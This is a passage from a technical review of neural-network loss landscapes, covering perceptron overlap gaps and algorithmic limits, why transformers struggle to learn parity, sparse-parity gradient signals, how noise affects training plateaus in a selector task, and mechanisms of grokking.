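Gamarnik and colleagues looked for an obstacle in the distances between solutions. The overlap of two settings is the average product of their corresponding weights. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ in half the weights. A problem has an overlap gap if no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so any two are either close together or far apart. For κ = 1, they proved that this gap exists when α is at least 1.71. They also proved that when α is at least 1.667, no three solutions can all be the same distance apart, for certain values of that distance.

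An overlap gap constrains every solution, including rare ones, whereas isolation is a property of most solutions. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) illustrates this difference with the symmetric perceptron, whose typical solutions are far apart at every α, even where algorithms succeed.

The gap prevents any stable algorithm from succeeding, where stable means that a small change in the patterns changes the answer only slightly. Suppose such an algorithm solves one set of patterns, and the patterns then change gradually into an unrelated set. The answer must move in small steps from the first solution to one that has little in common with it, so its overlap with the first solution has to pass through the forbidden range. The gap also holds between solutions of partly changed problems, so the algorithm must fail somewhere along the way.

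Gamarnik and colleagues obtained a strong result by using groups of many solutions and small thresholds. For κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.14. The best known efficient algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, works up to a constant times κ², where κ² = 0.0001. Stable algorithms fail above a constant times κ²·log₂(1/κ), where κ²·log₂(1/κ) ≈ 0.0007. Apart from the constants, the proof therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between the values of α where solutions exist and those where algorithms find them.

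It is still unknown whether the gap also stops algorithms that are not stable. Stojnic (2026) points out in *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* that a gap does not always make a problem hard, since the shortest-path problem has an overlap gap and an efficient algorithm.

### Where the perceptron becomes hard

Two calculations from January 2026 give very different answers for κ = 1. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) counts chains of solutions instead of single solutions. Each solution in a chain differs from the previous one in a small fraction of the weights, and the calculation takes the limit as that fraction goes to zero. This "connected ensemble" leaves out isolated solutions because they have no nearby solution to connect to. The calculation also gives the typical overlap between distant solutions in a chain.

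In the simplest chains, each solution depends only on its immediate neighbours. At κ = 1, local algorithms can reach these chains up to α ≈ 0.74. When Barbier allows correlations between distant solutions in a chain, chains exist up to 0.98. As α approaches that value, the solutions along a chain stay similar for longer, and their outputs move further from the edges of the permitted range. Above 0.98 the equations no longer have a solution, and Barbier concludes that only isolated solutions remain and training becomes hard. The corresponding limits are 0.70 for κ = 0.75 and 1.33 for κ = 1.25.

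Barbier's conclusion that only isolated solutions remain cannot be right as it stands, because Abbe, Li and Sly proved that connected clusters exist up to 1.816. Barbier's calculation covers only chains in which every link has the same statistical weight, and he leaves open whether other weightings would reveal more. The value 0.98 is best understood as the point where these equal-weight chains disappear. Algorithms may still find other kinds of connected solutions above it.

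Stojnic instead estimates that the limit for efficient algorithms is 1.59 to 1.60. His method produces a sequence of increasingly refined estimates. The second is 1.816, which matches the exact limit for the existence of solutions, and the next five fall from 1.658 to 1.602. He conjectures that the sequence converges to this algorithmic limit. In an earlier calculation of how densely solutions can cluster, the dense regions broke up at about 1.58.

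| α at κ = 1 | What changes there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Barbier's simplest chains become unreachable | Physicists' calculation |
| 0.98 | Barbier's more general chains disappear | Physicists' calculation |
| 1.58 | Dense regions of solutions break up | Physicists' calculation |
| 1.59–1.60 | Efficient algorithms fail, according to Stojnic | Conjecture |
| 1.667 | Certain triples of solutions disappear | Proof |
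| 1.71 | An overlap gap exists for pairs | Proof |
| 1.816 | Solutions cease to exist | Proof |

Stojnic also tested a descent algorithm, with up to 2,000 restarts, and it came close to his fourth estimate over a wide range of κ. But the restarts took so much computation that for larger κ he could test only networks of moderate size. Repeated attempts may find solutions in networks of that size that they would not find in a large one.

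Better evidence comes from the older, asymmetric perceptron, in which each output only has to exceed a threshold. Solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.833, and the best algorithms reach 0.75 to 0.77. The calculation of dense regions predicts that these regions break up between 0.77 and 0.78. This agreement is a reason to expect the limit in the symmetric case to be nearer 1.6 than 1. An algorithm that reliably solved large symmetric problems at α = 1.3, for example, would rule out a limit of 0.98.

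### Narrow basins in ordinary networks

A solution can be strictly isolated only if the weights are discrete. In a network with continuous weights, a small enough change hardly affects the loss, so every good solution has good neighbours, though its basin may still be extremely narrow.

*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* describes a network built to have such a solution. It has five layers of five neurons each and 136 parameters. The researchers set the parameters by hand so that the network computed a rapid zigzag added to a simple curve. They then trained networks of the same shape to reproduce this output, from 320,000 random starts with two optimisers. No run succeeded, and nearly all produced the simple curve with the zigzag smoothed out.

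The trained networks ended about 10 units away from the hand-built solution in parameter space. The researchers moved the hand-built weights by random amounts of up to 2 units, trained again, and found that the basin around the solution was very narrow. In 136 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has 10⁻¹³⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 10. Reordering the neurons gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ equivalent solutions, which is far too few to offset that ratio.

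Small volume alone would not have prevented success, but the loss was nearly flat until just before the solution, so no slope led there.

### Why transformers fail to learn parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can compute parity with suitable parameters, but transformers do not learn it in practice. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are sensitive functions hard for transformers?*, traced this failure to sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. Parity has sensitivity N on every string of N bits. Hahn and Rofin argued that a transformer whose output is sensitive to many bits sits at an isolated point in parameter space, where small changes to the parameters stop it from computing the function.

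The cause lies in how attention combines information. An attention head takes a weighted average over all the positions in the text. If the weights are spread out, one bit among N changes the result by only about 1/N. To give different answers to two strings that differ in one bit, the network has to amplify this small difference. It can do so with layer normalisation, a step that rescales each internal vector by dividing it by

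√(σ² + ε)

where σ² is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If σ² is tiny, the division greatly amplifies any difference. But σ² is tiny only for special settings of the parameters.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, formalized this view as a theorem about volume. They consider a transformer whose parameters lie in a bounded region and require a fixed margin ξ, meaning that its output must be at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, for strings of every length.

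If ε is above zero, each layer can amplify a difference by at most about 1/√ε. For long enough strings, changing one bit then has an effect smaller than the gap of 2ξ between the two answers, so no setting of the parameters can compute a function that depends on its input at every length. This is a limit on what the network can represent, so it does not explain a failure to learn. It may also matter only for extremely long strings. With a typical ε of 10⁻⁵ and two layers, the bound on amplification is about 10¹⁰, so the limit applies only from lengths of around ten billion, before counting the other constants.

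The main theorem covers ε = 0, where amplification has no upper limit. Let the network have L layers and vectors of D numbers, and choose its parameters uniformly at random. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large N, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

of the strings of length N have sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. This is informative only if D is more than about ten times L. A function with fewer such strings than the formula requires, at arbitrarily large lengths, therefore occupies a region of zero volume, or "measure zero". Parity has none. Neither does the function FIRST, which simply reports the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The majority function has a great many, since a flip matters only when the numbers of zeros and ones are nearly equal.

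Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on these functions, using 10,000 strings of 100 bits:

| Function | Sensitivity | Volume according to the theorem | Result at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N on every string | Zero | Not learned |
| FIRST | 1 on every string | Zero | Learned perfectly |
| Majority | 0 on most strings | Not determined | Learned perfectly |

The theorem puts parity and FIRST in the same class, yet the trained networks learned FIRST and not parity. Kövér and colleagues explain that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings. They drew the network widths at random, up to 1,024, and 100 bits is far too short for some of these networks. With two layers of width 1,024, the theorem's minimum number of zero-sensitivity strings is larger than the total number of strings until the strings are about 2,900 bits long. Average sensitivity, which at 100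 bits is 1 for FIRST and 100 for parity, fits the training results better.

Their measurements of untrained transformers are more relevant to practical lengths. Across 500 random networks for each of four ways of setting the initial weights, most 100-bit strings had a sensitivity at or near zero. Most functions are much more sensitive. If a coin toss decided each string's answer, only about one of the 2^100 possible strings would have sensitivity zero on average. Random transformers therefore favour insensitive functions, and this bias remained after training.

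### From zero volume to unlearnable

Kövér and colleagues describe functions such as parity as provably unlearnable for long enough inputs. However, training can find solutions that a random start misses. In the two-weight network with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the perfect solutions form a curve with zero area, so a random start has no chance of landing exactly on it. Gradient descent still converges to the curve from almost anywhere.

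They also argue that if random initialisation never produces parity, Bayesian learning never will, because a posterior cannot give any probability to a set that has none under the prior. But SGD is not a Bayesian sampler, as the previous section explained, and even a Bayesian learner could come arbitrarily close to a set of measure zero.

At any single length, the parameter settings that compute parity occupy a positive volume. If a transformer computes parity on all 100-bit strings with more than the required margin, any small enough change to its parameters leaves every answer correct, provided that no variance in layer normalisation is exactly zero. The volume vanishes only because the theorem requires one setting to work at every length, which training on 100-bit strings does not require.

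The theorem does support the weaker conclusion that, under its assumptions, a transformer that has learned FIRST at length 100 will almost certainly fail at some greater length. For nearly any learning rate and a reasonably smooth loss, one step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. After any finite number of steps from a random start, the network is therefore still outside the measure-zero set, though it may be close. This limits how far a learned rule extends to longer strings, but it does not show that training cannot learn parity at a given length, which depends on the slope of the loss.

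### Parity on hidden bits

Sparse parity isolates the question of slope. The input has 50 bits, and the answer is the parity of three of them. The learner does not know which three, so there are 50 × 49 × 48/6 = 19,600 possibilities. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, parity is their product, so the answer is y = x₁x₂x₃ when the hidden bits are the first three. As in any parity problem, knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer, so a network that uses two of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance.

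The gradient of the mean-square loss on a network f has two parts. One depends only on the network, and the other is the average of y times g, where g is the derivative of f with respect to the parameter. Only this second part depends on the hidden bits. The 19,600 possible answers are uncorrelated with one another, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of a function's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so the typical correlation is at most 1/√19,600, or 1/140.

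A minibatch of B examples estimates the average with an error of about 1/√B, so detecting a correlation of 1/140 takes about 19,600 examples, roughly the number of possibilities. If the answer can be the parity of any subset of the 50 bits, there are 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and the typical correlation is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which would take about 10¹⁵ examples to detect.

The data contain far more information than the gradient does. Parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the hidden subset from little more than 50 error-free examples. Gradient descent cannot use this method because it receives only averages over the data. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem by Kearns that no algorithm relying on such averages, measured with realistic precision, can learn every parity function in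 a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent, and Abbe and colleagues extended it to minibatch SGD, with limits on gradient precision and minibatch size.

### Hidden progress

In practice, networks do learn sparse parities when few bits matter. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, but *Hidden progress in deep learning* (Barak et al., 2022) showed that SGD makes progress during the flat period. The averaged gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, and SGD gradually amplifies the difference, so the network does not find the answer by blind search, although the loss curve makes it look that way.

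A single neuron is enough to show how this works. Suppose that all 50 of its incoming weights are equal and that it is active when more than half of the bits are +1. The gradient for the weight on bit i is then proportional to the average of

y · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0)

If bit i is one of the hidden three, it appears twice in the product and cancels, leaving a product of two bits. This product averages 0.00115 over active inputs, not zero, because requiring most bits to be +1 makes the bits slightly dependent on one another. For any other bit, the product has four bits and averages −0.00007. The gradient is therefore about 16 times stronger on the weights for the three hidden bits.

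This signal is still very weak. The corresponding value for a single example varies by about 0.67, so it takes about 340,000 examples for the signal to equal the noise. Over many steps, the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps while the noise grows only as its square root, so the relevant weights slowly outgrow the others. The loss barely changes at first, because the network's output matches the answer only through the combined effect of all three weights.

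Sparse parity is hard because the signal is weak, and training may have a direction even when the loss curve is flat. Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps grows roughly as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. A blind search would show similar growth. Measuring the weights during the plateau can distinguish blind search from gradual learning, because only gradual learning makes the relevant weights grow larger than the others before the loss drops.

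### A landscape without traps that is still hard

Furman and colleagues proved that a problem this difficult need not have a loss landscape full of bad minima. They studied tree tensor networks, which replace the chain of matrices in a deep linear network with a tree. Each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a table of trainable numbers. A node's output is linear in each incoming vector separately but not in all of them together, just as the product of two numbers is linear in each factor but not in the pair.

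These networks can compute parity. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, a node with eight entries, each 0 or 1, can output the parity of its two inputs. A tree of n − 1 such nodes then gives the parity of n bits, and changing some of the tables makes the tree ignore any chosen bits. The networks can therefore represent every parity function, and Kearns's theorem applies to them.

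Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved, and checked with the proof assistant Lean, that every local minimum of minimum norm is a global minimum. A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. Training that starts at a minimum-norm setting and takes very small steps stays at minimum-norm settings. They also proved that from any imperfect setting, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. These results hold for every function the network can represent, including parity. They assume a squared loss averaged over all possible inputs, and Furman and colleagues give examples of bad minima that appear without their assumptions.

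They suggest that very flat saddles cause the difficulty. One such saddle is the point where every entry of every table is ½. There the network outputs the same vector, (½, ½), for every input. Its output can start to follow the parity of all n bits only if every one of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree moves away from ½. The useful change is therefore a product of at least n/2 small numbers. Near the saddle, moving a distance r lowers the loss by at most

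C · r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. With 32 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷. If C were 1 and the loss fell at exactly this rate, gradient descent would need about 4 × 10¹² units of time to get away from a starting distance of 0.1.

The result refutes the idea that a landscape without bad minima must be easy to train on. It does not show that this saddle makes parity hard, because Furman and colleagues did not prove that training comes near it. Their calculation also concerns the parity of all n bits, a single known function that a learner could be designed to compute from the start, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset.

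Even so, SGD could not follow so slight a slope in practice, because a change in the loss of 10⁻¹⁷ near the saddle is far smaller than the random error of any minibatch. A better optimiser would have the same difficulty if it also relied on averages over the data. Dauphin and colleagues' method, for example, would have no downward curvature to use at this saddle.

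## Whether noise shortens or lengthens a plateau

The effect of increasing only the noise differs between the barrier, saddle and volume views. For a network behind a barrier ten times as high as the temperature, doubling the temperature shortens the average wait by a factor of about 150. At the saddle with a downward curvature of 0.01 described earlier, the same doubling shortens the escape time by only about 4%. In a valley that narrows as it descends, more noise lengthens the wait.

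The effect at a saddle is small even though noise acts throughout the plateau. Suppose each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηκ, where κ is the downward curvature, and adds independent noise of variance ω². *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the mean-square displacement after t steps:

(1 + ηκ)^(2t)·x₀² + ω²·[(1 + ηκ)^(2t) − 1]/[(1 + ηκ)² − 1]

Both terms soon grow at the same rate, so the noise has the same effect as a larger starting displacement. The escape time depends only on the logarithm of that displacement.

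If the noise includes rare, very large kicks, the wait at a barrier depends on the barrier's width, not exponentially on its height. More noise would still shorten the wait, so a plateau that lengthens with noise is evidence against a barrier whether or not the noise includes such kicks.

### The selector task

Sahasrabudhe ran the most direct test of these predictions, on a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters. The network reads a six-character string and a two-character selector and must produce a four-character answer. Each string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which is correct. A network that ignores the selector can at best give each candidate a probability of 1/K, which yields a loss of log K, or about 3.0 when K = 20. The loss fell to log K within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and later dropped almost to zero. Sahasrabudhe measured the wait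 as the number of steps until the loss fell below half of log K.

In the learning-rate sweep, K was 20 and the batch size was 128. Raising the learning rate nearly sevenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.002, made the wait 3.6 times longer, from 2,100 steps to 7,550. The corresponding "token" counts, 269,000 and 966,000, are steps times batch size, so they count training examples. Training failed at a learning rate of 0.005. Larger steps would normally shorten a plateau, so the much longer wait is the opposite of what a barrier would be expected to cause.

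The batch-size sweep kept the learning rate at 0.001:

| Batch size | Wait in steps | Wait in examples |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Smaller batches, which are noisier, lengthened the wait 23-fold in steps but at most 1.8-fold in examples. The unit matters because a noiseless descent would take the same number of steps at every batch size, whereas a network that must be trained on each example a certain number of times would take the same number of examples. Sahasrabudhe also found that the wait was about 1,600 steps with a training set of 10,000 examples and 3,950 with one of 20,000, whatever the value of K. Both waits equal 20 to 25 passes through the data, which supports counting examples.

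When the wait is counted in examples, less noise does not always shorten it, since the least noisy setting took longer than the two before it. A warm-up may explain this. The standard setup raises the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps, which make up half of the wait at a batch size of 512 but only 2% at 32. If every run used this warm-up, subtracting those steps would make the wait fall steadily as batch size grows, from 726,000 examples to 256,000. Subtracting all of them overcorrects, because the network also learns during the warm-up.

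### How far the sweeps can be trusted

Most of these figures come from one random seed per setting. Where Sahasrabudhe used three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean. Runs with apparently identical settings also differed widely. With K = 20, the wait was 3,200 steps in the batch-size sweep, 3,950 in a sweep of dataset size, and about 8,700 in the run used to time changes inside the network. Differences of 12% or 25% between batch sizes therefore mean little, and even the 3.6-fold effect of the learning rate is not much larger than the variation between these runs.

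The runs with three seeds give stronger but less consistent evidence. For K = 20, the mean wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003, too large an increase to attribute to chance. For K = 5, the mean wait was 2,850, 3,250 and 2,183 steps at rates of 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01, and for K = 10 it rose and then fell slightly. These figures exclude every setting at which any of the three runs failed to finish within 50,000 steps. Failures occurred at the highest rates, so the figures leave out the longest waits.

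The spread between seeds helps distinguish a barrier from an ordinary saddle. At a barrier, the spread should be about as large as the average wait. All nine groups of three runs had spreads of 71% or less, which would have a chance of no more than about 1% at a barrier. At an ordinary saddle, the spread should be nearer 10%, but the median here was 31%.

The optimiser complicates both sweeps. Sahasrabudhe used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, including noise. If noise dominates the gradient, cutting the batch size from 512 to 32 makes this estimate about four times larger, so the useful part of each step becomes about four times smaller. The plateau would therefore last more steps even if noise exerted no force on the network. The learning rate still sets the length of each step, as it does with SGD, but η/B is no longer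 the temperature.

The theory of how plain gradient descent escapes saddles doesn't fit this optimiser either. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a downward curvature of 0.005, a displacement would take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, but the network left the plateau within a few thousand. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) shows how much the optimiser can affect the length of a plateau. In a small transformer that had to find the relevant position in a sequence, doubling the sequence length roughly doubled the plateau under SGD but lengthened it by only about half under Adam.

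### What happened during the plateau

The curvature is better evidence against a barrier than either sweep. For K = 10, 20 and 36, the smallest curvature was negative during the plateau and became slightly positive after the loss dropped. The sign stayed the same when Sahasrabudhe varied the amount of data and the number of iterations in the calculation. The network was therefore at a saddle, although the measurement does not show that it left along the direction of negative curvature. That direction was often shallower than the figure of 0.005 suggests, since the largest curvature was on average about 12,000 times stronger at K = 20.

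The network also made progress before the loss dropped. To find out when it began to use the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and measured how much the loss rose. At K = 20, the rise became detectable at about step 2,750, and the drop came at about step 8,700. On average across the values of K, the rise preceded the drop by about half the wait. Part of this lead comes from the thresholds, because a rise of 0.1 counted as using the selector, while at K = 20 the loss had to fall by about 1.5 to count as having dropped. But in another run with K = 20, accuracy also rose during the wait, from 8% about halfway through to 19% about three quarters of the way through, compared with 5% for guessing among the candidates.

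Sahasrabudhe traced the change to an attention head in the first layer that routes information from the selector. At K = 20, switching this head off in the middle of the transition raised the loss by 1.72, while switching off any other head raised it by at most 1.07. Before the transition, switching it off raised the loss by only 0.02, so the evidence that it forms during the plateau is indirect, because the shuffling test covers the whole network. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention also improved before the loss fell in other small transformers. They also showed that directly altering attention changes the length of the plateau, which is stronger evidence that building the attention pattern takes up much of the plateau.

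Gradual progress of this kind is evidence against a barrier, because waiting at a barrier brings a network no closer to escape. Sahasrabudhe describes the plateau as a random walk because successive movements of the weights had a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, compared with 0.8 at the drop. But if this 0.04 reflects a steady drift, the drift is a fifth of the length of each movement, and the accumulated drift would exceed the accumulated random part after about 25 movements.

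### How noise can prolong a saddle

Sahasrabudhe attributes the longer waits to an entropic force. This is compatible with the saddle, as a solved model shows. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, studied a neuron that must find one unknown direction among d input dimensions in order to compute the square of the input along it. At a random start, the loss is flat in almost every direction and slopes down only towards the target. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction f is approximately

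ln(fd + 1 − f)/(8 − 48γ − 4γΔ)

where γ is the learning rate, Δ is the variance of the errors in the labels, and each example advances time by γ/d. Without label errors, the neuron needs the fewest examples when γ = 1/12. It needs a third more at half that rate, 6.5 times as many at γ = 0.16, and never learns above 1/6.

The terms containing γ in the denominator come from noise. Each noisy step moves the weights in many irrelevant directions, and restoring the weight vector to its fixed length then shrinks its overlap with the target. This is an entropic force, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space has nearly zero overlap with the target. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) derives a similar force in a related model and shows that it can form an entropic barrier. In simulations with 3,000 input dimensions, Arnaboldi and colleagues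 found that random differences between runs hardly changed the escape time, and concluded that randomness does not help the network escape.

Label errors lengthen the wait in this model, and Sahasrabudhe observed the same effect in the selector task. Replacing the correct answer with another candidate 10% of the time raised the wait from 410,000 examples to 640,000, and doing so 20% of the time raised it to 6.55 million. However, wrong answers also make the selector less informative, so this sweep changed the task as well as the noise level.

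A second mechanism does not involve volume at all. In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) studied saddles at which minibatch noise vanishes. Chen and colleagues' invariant sets, described earlier, can hold a network in the same way. Near such a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature on the current minibatch. In a typical run, the logarithm of the displacement grows per step by

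average of ln|1 − ηh| ≈ −η·(average of h) − ½η²·(average of h²)

At a saddle the average of h is negative, so the first term drives the network away, while the second term holds it back. Suppose h is −1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so that its average is −0.1. The number of steps a displacement needs to grow 10,000-fold is then:

| Learning rate | Typical run with noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
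| 0.05 | 2,460 | 1,850 |
| 0.10 | 1,830 | 930 |
| 0.15 | 2,390 | 620 |
| 0.20 | 46,000 | 470 |
| 0.25 | Never | 370 |

The wait shortens at first, then lengthens sharply just before escape becomes impossible. This resembles Sahasrabudhe's results at K = 20, where the wait rose fivefold between learning rates of 0.002 and 0.003 and training failed at 0.005. Smaller batches increase the average of h², so they also prolong the wait. The selector results could therefore come from this mechanism instead of an entropic force, if the minibatch noise is very weak in the directions that lead out of the plateau. Sahasrabudhe did not measure the noise in those directions.

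### The Arrhenius result under the same scrutiny

Ersoy and Wiesner found that more noise shortened the wait. They used 50 seeds at each learning rate, so even if the standard deviation of the waits equalled their mean, the standard error of each mean would be only about 14%. Seed variation is therefore a much smaller problem than in the selector experiment, but the effect of the learning rate is just as ambiguous. They varied the learning rate tenfold at a single batch size, and steps ten times as long would make a slow descent ten times faster even if the noise had no effect.

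Changing the batch size would separate the two effects. If Kramers' law holds, the number of steps multiplied by η should depend only on the temperature, so changing the batch size should have the same effect as the corresponding change in learning rate. Using all 512 training examples in each batch would remove the noise, and a network in a local minimum should then never escape. The spread of the 50 waits at each learning rate would provide another check.

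The two experiments need not conflict. Ersoy and Wiesner's networks started in a true local minimum, which they could leave only with noise, whereas Sahasrabudhe's network was at a saddle, which it could leave without noise. The same increase in noise could therefore shorten the plateau in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment and lengthen it in Sahasrabudhe's. Both results still need separate confirmation, especially Ersoy and Wiesner's, because Wang and Jacot's theorem casts doubt on whether minibatch noise can produce the escape they report.

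### A decisive test

A decisive experiment would save a network partway through its plateau and continue training from exactly that point under different kinds of noise. Otherwise, a change in the learning rate also changes where on the plateau the network ends up. Plain SGD at a fixed learning rate would avoid the complications of AdamW. The possible causes of the plateau then predict different combinations of results:

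| Cause of the plateau | No noise | More isotropic noise | More minibatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Never leaves | Much shorter wait | Much shorter wait, if the noise acts there |
| Ordinary saddle | Leaves | Slightly shorter wait | Slightly shorter wait |
| Saddle where minibatch noise vanishes | Leaves, unless exactly at the saddle | Slightly shorter wait | Longer wait |
| Valley that narrows as it descends | Leaves | Longer wait | Longer wait |

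Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, is essential because it separates the last two causes. Sahasrabudhe also proposes adding it to the gradient, along with gradient accumulation, which means combining the gradients of several minibatches before each step. Accumulation alone only imitates a larger batch, but a small change makes it possible to vary the noise while keeping both the step size and the data per step fixed. Compute the gradients g₁ to g₁₆ of 16 minibatches of 32 examples, and let ḡ be their mean. Then step along

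ḡ + ¼·Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This gradient has the same average and the same covariance as that of a single minibatch of 32, but every step uses 512 examples. Replacing ¼ with a smaller number gives less noise. A comparison with isotropic noise of the same total variance would show whether the direction of the noise matters.

Experiments need to measure the curvature throughout, along with the strength of the noise in the downward directions and whether the network leaves along them. If waits vary by 50%, runs with three different seeds give the mean to within about 29%, and runs with fifty give it to within about 7%. Some runs will still be on the plateau when training ends. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), runs on the hardest tasks stayed there for all 10,000 steps of training. The analysis has to count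 such runs as waits of at least that length, since dropping them would make the noisiest settings look faster than they are.

Several studies have carried out parts of this test. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports that adding Gaussian noise on top of minibatch noise could lower the training loss, and suggests that it helps networks escape local minima or cross early plateaus. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) found instead that adding even a little isotropic noise to full-batch gradients made training worse, and the network got stuck. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise did not reduce the loss any further, but switching to SGD did. This suggests that the structure of minibatch noise matters, though the final loss is not enough to tell whether the network was stuck at a minimum or a saddle.

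*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that a small transformer learning modular addition left its plateau under full-batch training, provided it had some weight decay. Minibatch noise was therefore not necessary for escape in that case.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the full design. It compares gradient descent, SGD, isotropic noise and Gaussian noise with the same covariance as SGD's. SGD learned the features in the same order as gradient descent but took longer, which counts against the idea that noise helps networks leave these saddles. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every feature, while the simulation with matching Gaussian noise took about 30. Matching the covariance was evidently not enough to reproduce SGD's timing, so the finite size of SGD's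 steps or the shape of its noise may also matter. The experiment used linear networks without a weight penalty, so it tested saddles and doesn't show how noise affects escape from a true local minimum.

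## What delays generalisation in grokking

In grokking, accuracy on unseen examples stays on a plateau long after the training loss has fallen almost to zero. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 in small networks learning modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 97. According to *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025), their network fitted the training examples within about 1,000 steps but needed about a million to generalise. The delay grew exponentially as the training set shrank.

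Some physicists compare the delay in generalisation to a phase transition, while others compare it to the slow relaxation of a glass. A third explanation is weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights after the network has fitted the training data.

### How the network adds

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit that a small transformer uses to add modulo p. The network represents each number a as a point on a few circles, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few frequencies k. It then multiplies coordinates to find where the sum lies on each circle:

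cos(2πk(a + b)/p) = cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p)·sin(2πkb/p)

The network finally scores each candidate answer c in proportion to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k. The correct answer scores highest because its cosine is 1 at every frequency. With p = 97, a single frequency barely separates it from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998 of the maximum. Using frequencies 1 and 10 together lowers that to 0.90.

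Nanda and colleagues also computed the loss the network would have if it used only these frequencies. This loss fell smoothly during the plateau, well before test accuracy jumped. The circuit therefore grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. This counts against the idea that the whole network stays in one state and then suddenly crosses to another, but it does not explain why the circuit grows so slowly.

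### A phase transition among neurons

In a first-order phase transition, such as the condensation of water vapour, a distinct new state becomes more probable than the old one. A barrier usually separates the two, so a system can stay in the old state long after this happens.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order phase transition for two kinds of network. One learns a function with linear and cubic parts that depend on the same single direction in the input, and the other learns modular addition. Both train with weight decay and thermal noise until they reach equilibrium, where their weights follow a Bayesian posterior.

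In the first model, let Φ be the overlap between a neuron's weights and the direction to be learned. When the number of input dimensions d is large, the probability of an overlap Φ is proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), so nearly all neurons sit at the lowest points of the function S. Which points are lowest depends on

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of training examples, N the number of neurons, σ² the strength of the noise and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. When u is small, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, and the neurons ignore the cubic part. At a u of about 30 in their main example, points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally low.

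As some neurons switch, the network's error falls, which gives the rest less advantage in switching, so switched and unswitched neurons coexist, like droplets in vapour. The switched share grows as u increases. In ensembles of 200 networks, the overlaps closely matched this theory up to the transition. The networks started to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network with fixed features would need about half a million.

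This is good evidence for a transition at equilibrium, but it does not explain the delay. The transition happens as the amount of data, the noise or the width changes, and Rubin and colleagues did not measure how it unfolds during training. Their main calculation also averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. For the transition to explain the delay, the delay would have to be the time noise takes to carry each neuron over the hump in S. The hump's height is proportional to the number of input dimensions, d, so Kramers' law would then predict that this time grows exponentially with d, but they did not test this.

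### A test of whether there is a transition

Physicists identify phase transitions by how a change sharpens as the system grows, because no finite system changes discontinuously. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to transformers learning modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They used the modulus p as the system's size and varied f, the fraction of all possible sums included in the training set. To detect the general solution, they measured how concentrated the variance of the network's internal activity was in the five directions with the most variance. Their measure m is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in those five directions and the variance in all the others.

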